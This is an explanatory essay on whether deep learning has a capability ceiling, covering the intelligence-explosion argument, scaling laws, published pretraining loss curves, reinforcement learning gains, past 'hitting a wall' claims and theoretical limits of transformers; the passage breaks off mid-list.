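# Does deep learning have a ceiling? Open-source sharing, memory and self-programming as reasons to expect none

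## What would it mean for deep learning to have a ceiling, and why might it have none?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, a large mathematical function loosely inspired by the brain, and "deep" refers to the number of layers it has. Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning, whether they write text, make images or operate software. The method became practical around 2012, and researchers have argued ever since about how far it can go. Some expect it to stall well short of human flexibility, while others expect no lasting limit. One argument for no lasting limit is that researchers build on each other's open work, systems with memory can reuse old solutions, and systems that write programs can improve themselves.

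A ceiling is a level of ability that a method cannot pass. This definition leaves open what would cause the limit. Knowing roughly how deep learning systems are made helps identify the possible causes.

### How a neural network learns

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the total. The weights, or parameters, hold everything the network has learned. According to *Deep Learning*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), the image-recognition network that set off the current era in 2012 had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units, and learned from roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories.

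At first the weights are random and so is the output. During training, the network receives an input, say a picture of a handwritten 7, and produces a guess. A formula called the loss expresses the size of the error as a number. An algorithm called back-propagation works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions the network gives good answers, even, if training goes well, for inputs that were not in its training data. Nobody writes the rules it ends up with. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, early layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes,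 which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

A modern language model goes through several rounds of training. The first and largest, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. (Researchers call the amount of calculation "compute".) Later rounds include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that works. This difference matters to the question of a ceiling because pretraining moves a model's output towards what people have already written, whereas a correct proof earns the same reward whether or not any human has written it before.

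A model's weights normally stay fixed during inference, when the finished model is run, but extra compute can still improve its results. "Reasoning" systems generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links them to particularly large gains in mathematics, programming and science. Developers also wrap models in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies tools, instructions and memory. A limit on the network alone may therefore not limit the whole system, and people who argue about ceilings sometimes disagree about which of the two they mean.

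### Four kinds of ceiling

A theoretical ceiling would mean that no setting of the weights could perform the task, however long the training. Even Marcus, a sceptic, accepts that there is no such ceiling for a large class of tasks. He writes that a deep learning system with unlimited data could in principle capture any fixed rule that pairs each of a finite set of inputs with one output. This leaves out the many tasks with infinitely many possible inputs, such as multiplying numbers of any length.

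When data sets the ceiling, suitable weights exist but training does not find them from the available examples. Marcus demonstrated this in 1997 by training small networks to copy numbers written in binary, so that the right answer to 12 was 12. All the training numbers were even. The networks learned to copy them, along with some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number, answering 14 when given 15. An even number in binary ends in 0, so the correct last digit was 0 in every training example, and nothing taught the network to connect the last output to the last input. Adding units or layers did not help, but including odd numbers in the training set presumably would have. This ceiling depends on both the data and the training procedure, and better data can raise it.

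Returns can diminish without progress ever hitting a wall, because each gain can take more resources than the one before. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If each step up takes ten times the compute of the last, the compute needed is a million times greater after six steps. No single step is impossible, but at some point nobody will pay for the next one.

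Progress also depends on resources, namely chips, electricity, money and text to train on. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists bottlenecks in data or energy as plausible causes of a slowdown or plateau before 2030, though it also describes steady progress and dramatic acceleration as plausible. Diminishing returns stop progress only when resources run short, but they can make that happen much sooner. Data can be a limit in two ways, through what the examples contain and how many there are.

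People who deny that deep learning has a ceiling may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that nobody has seen one yet. A stronger claim is that engineers can raise every ceiling they know of. The strongest is that progress is unbounded, meaning that deep learning will eventually exceed any given level of ability. Each new model that beats its predecessor supports the weakest claim, but no number of them can establish the strongest, because any finite series of successes is compatible with a ceiling just above the best result so far.

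### The argument that no limit lasts

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Researchers share methods, code and trained models, so their work accumulates and each group can start from where others stopped.
2. A system with memory can store its solutions and carry them over to new problems.
3. A system that writes programs can improve the program that determines how it works, or build a better successor, and the improved system can do the same again.
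4. Therefore no limit on deep learning lasts.

Premise 1 mostly concerns diminishing returns. If good ideas get harder to find, having more people search without repeating each other's work may compensate. Sharing also saves resources, since a university group can download a trained model instead of paying for pretraining. But everyone behind the leaders could gain while the leaders make no progress. The clearest example is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a cheap way to spread ability, but not one that can directly advance the state of the art, because the stronger model has to exist first.

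Memory bears on the ceiling from data because an old solution can stand in for new examples. It also bears on the ceiling from theory, because a growing external store gives a system room that its fixed weights lack. Premise 2 assumes that what is learned on one problem transfers to another. Marcus describes a test of this by researchers at the company Vicarious, on a system that had learned to play Breakout. The system failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Even a perfect memory of its solution would have been of little use in these slightly changed games.

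Premise 3 is the most ambitious because it suggests that returns may stop diminishing if the improver also improves. A program that redesigns its own training might also get more out of the same data. All the premises are weakest on resources. Sharing spreads the cost of training and better code lowers it, but someone still has to supply the chips and power.

This third premise is also by far the oldest. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His guess that it would most likely contain "vast artificial neural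 circuitry" was sound, but he wrongly expected it before 2000.

An argument closer to the modern one appeared in 2022 as a contest entry. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that would change its mind about AI. Beckstead, who announced the contest, put the chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could do any human job cheaply) by January 2043 at 20%. The entrant put the chance of human-level general AI within 15 years at over 80%. The entry argued that human originality is largely a matter of recombining earlier ideas, as Newton did, and that machines can recombine them too. It also predicted that models that write code would soon optimise their own source code. The entry expanded on a shorter, speculative post by the same writer and added new support, including a 2022 paper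 on a system that altered its own program, though only within narrow bounds.

That gives early forms of premises 1 and 3, but not premise 2, because the entry's argument doesn't depend on a system storing solutions and reusing them. The entrant claimed that engineers can move known ceilings, and guessed which ones they would move next, but did not claim that progress has no bound. The entrant forecast that chips would approach the limits of classical physics in under eight years and that larger clusters of processors would get around the problem. Growth in computing power would eventually stagnate anyway, and more of the progress would then have to come from better algorithms.

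### What the premises leave out

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The philosopher David Chalmers shows most of what is missing when he reconstructs Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). The argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more capable than its maker, ability after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, so 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain.

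Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail. The first generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Every system is better than the one that built it, but the total improvement over the start never exceeds about 21%. This is a ceiling, even though no generation ever reaches it.

In an intermediate case, each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number, giving 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Ability then grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double and more than 600,000 to double again. Progress can therefore be unbounded and still be too slow to matter in practice. A post by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, makes a similar point about continuous growth. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as T log T over time T, only slightly faster than a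 straight line. Premise 3, that the improved system can "do the same again", fits all of these patterns, so the outcome depends on how large each gain is.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this type, but he still finds proportionality fairly plausible. He suggests that Alan Turing was not much better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. This is a nice example but weak evidence, because it covers a single step that Chalmers picked for its huge payoff. The worry is that returns will diminish at later steps, such as the tenth or fiftieth.

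Even if returns hold up, the argument has other gaps. Programming ability might improve itself without improving other abilities. Chalmers distinguishes the capacity that amplifies itself from the capacities people care about, and he regards the strength of the link between them as an open question. Resources could also run short. Chalmers points out that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of energy or a similar resource, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines.

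The argument also depends on what counts as deep learning, because its premises don't restrict the improvers to the method they started with. If open research, or a system rewriting its own code, finds a very different way to learn, then AI gets past the limit without raising the ceiling on deep learning. A defender can reply that the label doesn't matter, but the claim is then about AI research in general, and the past successes of neural networks support it less directly.

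The argument is much easier to defend if it claims only that any ceiling lies well above the human level, and that the known ceilings below that level will move. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits somewhere. His version needs proportionality to hold only for enough generations, perhaps 100, to get far beyond human ability. He also expects AI built by machine learning to be "extendible". Once it exists, people can improve the learning algorithm and run the learning for longer. Evidence can count for or against this more limited forecast, and calling progress "unbounded" would only add to what has to be proved.

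### The sceptics, 2018 to 2020

The view that deep learning has a ceiling was still respectable well into the period of its success. Marcus wrote in 2018 that the method "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten concerns, including its need for large amounts of data, weak transfer, trouble with the nested structure of sentences, and inability to tell causes from correlations. The evidence for a ceiling included an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a single distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and average accuracy across sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

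Marcus traced many of these troubles to the problem he had seen in his experiment with even numbers, that networks filled in the gaps between their training examples but did not reach beyond them. His ceiling therefore comes mainly from data, and then from resources. He allowed that with infinite data and infinite compute there might be little need for any other technique, and nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far". He wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and variables, so part of his dispute with the optimists was over whether the solution would come from within deep learning or from outside it. Marcus returned to the theme in Nautilus' *Deep learning is hitting a wall* (2022), when the argument was about much larger models.

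Keras' *The limitations of deep learning*, an essay on the blog of a popular neural network library, made a stronger claim. It said that even with millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers had written for it, a deep learning model could not be trained to read a description and generate the code. That ceiling, which more data supposedly could not move, is gone. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described leading systems as writing functional software from simple prompts. These systems also rely on reinforcement learning and scaffolds, so training on paired examples alone did not produce this result. The essay's prediction therefore survives only as a claim about one training method.

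In interviews in 2019 and early 2020, 25 researchers together named 40 limitations that might keep deep learning from matching average adults at the thinking that economically relevant work requires. The interviews took place just before OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that made large language models famous. Most of the researchers worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest came from philosophy, mathematics, psychology, neuroscience and engineering. All of them considered deep learning useful.

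Optimists and pessimists disagreed on five questions: whether networks form abstract concepts, how far they can generalise, whether they can or need to build causal models that explain the world, whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough, and whether a learner has to intervene in a real environment instead of just observing. Both sides appealed to the same facts on each question. The optimists thought that new skills such as reasoning might appear with scale, and that the essential ideas might already be known. The pessimists, one of whom called the expectation of continued progress "blind faith unsupported by facts", thought that some of those ideas were missing and that deep learning needed disproportionate amounts of data for each new feature.

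Some of the 40 limitations now look outdated. One was that deep learning could not adequately build and parse sentences by the rules of grammar, yet systems now converse fluently in many languages. Others have lasted longer in some form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, still listed trouble with reasoning about physical space and with recovering from basic errors in long tasks. The number 40 deserves little weight, because the interviewer chose people for the variety of their views, several of the limitations overlap, and nobody checked which were real. The limitations that have been overcome are evidence that other known limits can be too, but they are much weaker evidence about limits that nobody in 2020 had thought to name.

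## Have the gains from training larger models levelled off?

Several limits that sceptics had listed disappeared after developers trained larger models on more text. To check whether this approach now brings diminishing returns, developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, then train a larger one and measure again. They have done this often enough to fit formulas to the results.

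### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and L is the average loss over all tokens. A token to which the model gave a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one to which it gave 1% has a loss of 4.6.

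N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A/Nᵃ is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss due to the limited text. A and B set how large these losses are, while the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E would remain even if the model and the text were infinitely large, because no predictor can be certain which word a writer will choose next.

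The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the text term is 0.163, so L is about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and L falls to about 1.81.

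Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so this step takes 100 times as much compute. It halves the reducible part of the loss, the part above E, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again and bring L to about 1.75. Cutting the reducible part to a tenth of Chinchilla's would take around five million times Chinchilla's compute. Under the formula, the loss never stops falling as compute grows, but the compute needed for further large reductions becomes absurdly large.

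In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, recovered the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and found that the formula, with its published constants, fitted them poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Under these constants the same tenfold step in size and text lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89 and removes a little more than half of the reducible part, so the rate of return hardly changes. But the floor rises to 1.82, which is higher than the loss of 1.81 that the old constants predicted for the larger model. This matters for any argument that relies on the exact height of the floor.

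Both versions also assume that the quality of the text and the design of the network stay the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both. They took a public model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Judged by ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Models learned more from a token of 2025 text than from a token of 2019 text, and a formula that only counts tokens cannot capture this difference. Their largest runs used a tiny fraction of the compute behind a leading model, so the ratio between the two gains may be different at full scale.

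The coding start-up Magic offers a more recent and much larger example. According to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic's recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic also plotted loss on private code against compute. Four runs, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before, reached 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte (a measure of loss that can be compared between models). Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because the loss was still falling at the last step, but by less than half as much as at the step before. A developer can therefore get diminishing returns from adding compute to one recipe and still get a lower loss from the same compute when someone improves the recipe.

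### A floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

E measures how unpredictable the text is, not how good a model can get. Even a perfect predictor of fair coin tosses has a loss of 0.69 per toss, which no improvement could reduce. A model whose loss has fallen to E could still answer every factual question correctly, because the remaining loss might come entirely from choices that don't matter, such as whether the writer put "big" or "large".

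Loss is also an average, so a few important errors may barely affect it. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works, and that a better model gives the right token a 90% chance where its predecessor gave it 10%. The proof now usually succeeds, but the average loss has fallen by only about 0.002. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss, however capable it is otherwise, because it gives zero probability to something that happens.

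A model would need much more than human ability to reach the floor, E, by predicting human text perfectly. For example, a physics paper may report a measurement that took years to make. The researchers only had to write the number down, but a model that predicted it from the introduction would need to be extraordinarily good at physics. So if there is a ceiling near the human level, E does not explain it.

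Loss is still useful. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If loss stopped falling for a long time, that would be bad news for anyone who expected progress to come from scale.

### OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2026

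For years outsiders had to guess whether such a halt had happened, because the leading developers kept their loss figures secret. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. On that view the loss is the most important number to track, and he proposed that developers use it to agree on common limits to the pace of development.

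OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 0.91. Later models got below 0.8. These figures don't contradict Chinchilla's supposed floor of 1.69, even though they are far below it, because a floor applies only to the kind of text used to estimate it. OpenAI tested its models on computer code, which is much easier to predict than ordinary writing.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old pace and less than eight months at the new one. The new pace is about seven times the old one, but this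 ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten.

So pretraining had not levelled off for good, but it did level off for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

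A forum comment by the pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the flat stretch ended because OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. On this account, two years of ordinary research progress arrived at once, and OpenAI could use compute that was already available. The comment cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The averages fit this explanation reasonably well. From GPT-4 to late 2026 the loss fell by at least 0.11, or 0.03 a year, which is slightly faster than the old trend but far from seven times faster. If gw is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up, and the loss figures for 2027 will show whether it does.

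When Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, METR found that the loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports that METR, in its update, gave as one possible reason that Anthropic's loss had kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. If one laboratory stalls while another keeps improving with broadly the same method, the method is probably not the cause of the stall.

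The measure has weaknesses that could distort the curve's shape. The test text is a fixed sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the break is partly an artefact of measurement. He objects that recent models train on more code, so they would improve on this test even if they had learned nothing else. A model could also do better on the test if its training included other parts of the same codebase. Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material correlated strongly across 19 open-weight models, which gives some reassurance about the choice of code. But those models came from other developers and the test used other code, so OpenAI's curve could still be unusual.

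Another problem is that loss per token depends on how the text is divided into tokens. A model with a total loss of 900 on a passage of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token. If the same passage is divided into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token. GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, it may hide some improvement in the period that looks flat.

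The chart plots loss against date, which is its most serious shortcoming for this question. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which is needed to judge how much size still helps. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases much less. That is at most about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. Under the 2022 constants, such an increase would lower the loss on Chinchilla's kind of text by roughly 0.13. Size alone is a poor explanation for the difference between a 2022 chatbot and a 2026 research agent, and better recipes and later training must account for much of it.

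### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it cannot reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
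|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it also comes from the long chains of reasoning that o3 writes before it answers, which reinforcement learning made useful. GPT-4.5 was improved the older way, by making it better at predicting text, and scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical prediction losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

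A model trained on a lot of mathematics may solve a hard problem once in fifty attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did on that attempt, until it usually succeeds. These gains could run out on problems the model never solves, since those produce no reward to learn from. A better pretrained model solves more problems by luck, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to strengthen. The two kinds of training may therefore depend on each other more than they seem to when treated as rivals.

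Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR made a related suggestion in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They had noticed that the dramatic break in OpenAI's loss did not appear in two broad indices of ability. They proposed that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output, separately from how well they predict each one. Progress in using long outputs could have kept OpenAI's benchmark scores rising while the loss stood still, which would explain why the trend in ability looks smoother than the trend in loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished note, and it is hard to test without more data from the laboratories.

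To estimate how much progress happens at a fixed loss, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts an open-weight reasoning model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the improvement would have happened without better prediction, and the rest accompanied better prediction. The result may not apply to the leading closed models. Some open-weight developers may also have trained on the outputs of stronger models, which would count here as progress at a fixed loss.

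Ord thinks the new source of gains, reinforcement learning, uses compute very inefficiently. In two essays from the autumn of 2025, he argued that it extracts between a thousand and a million times less information from a given amount of compute than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to about 2.8 bits of information per token. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. By this crude count, it gets about 28,000 times less information per token.

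He then estimated from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer thinking does to produce the same improvement. A gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next, which takes about 100 times the pretraining compute, would need roughly a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

Ord attributed the quick early gains to reinforcement learning having started as a tiny share of the training budget. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Ord concluded that developers were near the end of the stage when they could scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total compute, and that they might be losing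 their ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

A year later that hasn't happened. Pretraining started to improve again at OpenAI, and abilities kept rising at Anthropic with training runs that McCandlish describes as smaller than people assume. The renewed interest in pretraining is partly what we would expect from Ord's argument, since laboratories that found reinforcement learning too expensive would have had good reason to go back to it. His estimate of the exchange rate may be right for the recipe behind those 2024 charts, but like the constants for Chinchilla, it holds for one recipe, and someone can find a better one.

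In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the ability scores of OpenAI's models started to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Others have credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same one-off benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. In that case, each laboratory's pace doubled once and has been steady since, so progress has neither levelled off nor kept accelerating.

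Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on every measure it examined. An index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, rose in a straight line throughout. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration is specific to the kinds of task developers train on, and a measure of general ability would show a smaller acceleration.

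### Three walls

Headlines have announced the end of progress at least three times. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, traces the phrase "hitting a wall" to Marcus's *Nautilus* essay of March 2022. Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding, as Moore's law might, and that they described word prediction, while AI needed comprehension. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the loss on OpenAI's test had dropped from 0.99 to 0.91, one of the larger falls on the chart. The essay was badly timed as a warning that scaling was about to stop working. Its point that prediction and understanding differ doesn't depend on the timing, and the figures for GPT-4o and o3 tend to support it.

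The claim in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall had better evidence behind it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential believer in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at programming. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, written that November, collects these reports and notes that OpenAI's staff and other researchers blamed a shortage of good text. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its loss was 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o, which is a real but disappointing improvement.

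The reports were therefore right about OpenAI's pretraining, and stayed right for more than a year. They misled people who applied them to AI as a whole, because o1 was already out. Obsolete recognised this at the time and called o1 a possible way forward, with doubts about the cost. OpenAI's chart for o1 used a logarithmic scale for compute, so each equal gain in performance took several times as much thinking as the one before.

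Progress then sped up, after developers had moved from one approach, where returns had diminished, to another. METR also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on a later update, reports that it doubled every three and a half months for more recent models, or grew about tenfold a year.

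The next claims that AI had hit a wall followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Expectations were enormous, and the model seemed merely good. *New Scientist* took its modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing, and headlines in the *Financial Times* and the *New Yorker* asked whether AI had stalled. The case was much weaker than in 2024 because it rested mainly on one product falling short of its publicity. Progress in pretraining at OpenAI was indeed still flat. The break that METR dates to February 2026 came six months later, as did the steepest fall in loss on OpenAI's chart since GPT-4.

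### Why steady progress can be made of things that stop

Lovely explains these false alarms by arguing that "AI progress" is really many separate improvements. Each follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat as the idea runs out. Researchers are always working on the next idea, so a new curve often begins to climb as the old one levels off, a process Lovely compares to a relay race. Someone who sees a single curve flatten may wrongly conclude that all progress is flattening. Lovely wrote the essay in late 2025 and published it a year later, and developments in between supported its argument.

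Moore's law is his main precedent. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, although for much of that time experts pointed to physical limits on the technique then in use. They were often right about those limits, but engineers changed the technique, for example by switching to another wavelength of light when the old one could no longer print finer circuits.

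Whether a series of S-curves adds up to steady growth depends on how often new ideas arrive. Suppose that each new idea eventually makes training three times as efficient. If one arrives every year, five of them multiply efficiency by 243 in five years, and the result is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the same five take 31 years. We can't tell from the individual curves which of these cases we are in. Successive S-curves can produce steady growth, but only if new ideas keep coming, and someone who expects a ceiling doubts that they will.

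Moore's law has itself slowed, to a doubling about every three years according to Intel's chief executive, and Lovely accepts that progress in AI can't continue forever. The failure of earlier predictions of a plateau is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because even if a lasting plateau started next year, every earlier announcement of it would have been wrong. The three failures do count against particular reasons for expecting a plateau soon. A shortage of text and a disappointing flagship model were both taken as signs that progress was ending, but it continued. Anyone who gives the same reasons again should explain what has changed. The record is little evidence against predictions that give new reasons or place the limit well beyond current ability.

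Forecasters as a group have lately made the opposite mistake and expected too little of AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions of all kinds, were furthest off, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies expected too much, by a small margin.

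Todd was more optimistic than most and had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% in September. That is hard to reconcile with gains having levelled off in 2024 or 2025. But 18 months is a short period, the forecasters' errors probably had common causes, and revenue measures demand as well as ability. FrontierMath scores can also rise by only six more points, so the benchmark will be of little use for judging whether the next few models are still improving.

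## Is there anything a neural network cannot compute or learn in principle?

Some tasks could lie beyond neural networks, however fast benchmark scores rise. Theorists have proved much about what networks can and cannot do, and the results can look contradictory. For example, networks can approximate any function, yet they cannot keep track of five shuffled cups. The results are compatible because some concern whether any network could represent a solution to a task, while others concern whether one network of fixed size could carry out the solution on inputs of every length. Whether training would find such a network is a separate problem, and theorists know much less about it.

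### Representing a solution

The universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved around 1989, is about representation. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε, however small. Some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of f everywhere in that region. Its output is

g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Here x is the list of inputs, m is the number of units, σ is the curve that every unit applies, and the w, b and c are weights. The case of one input shows why this works. If σ rises steeply from 0 to 1, subtracting one unit from another that switches on slightly earlier gives a narrow bump. A row of bumps of different heights can follow any continuous curve, much as the bars of a histogram do.

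The theorem puts no limit on m. If ten bumps are enough for one input, the same method needs 10²⁰ bumps for twenty inputs. The theorem also covers only a fixed number of inputs within a fixed range, and it doesn't show how to find the weights. A large enough lookup table would satisfy a similar theorem, so universal approximation is weak evidence that deep learning has no ceiling. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a 2020 result of the same type for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models.

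### A fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer uses an operation called attention to bring information from earlier tokens into each token, then performs a small calculation on each token separately. A layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of work to choose its next token, whether the preceding text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Longer texts require more calculation, but the extra work is done in parallel.

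Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits. The circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, together with threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it at every input length n, with the same depth for all n and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. (A simple program must also be able to write out the circuit for each n.) Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, under three main assumptions:

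- The number of layers is fixed.
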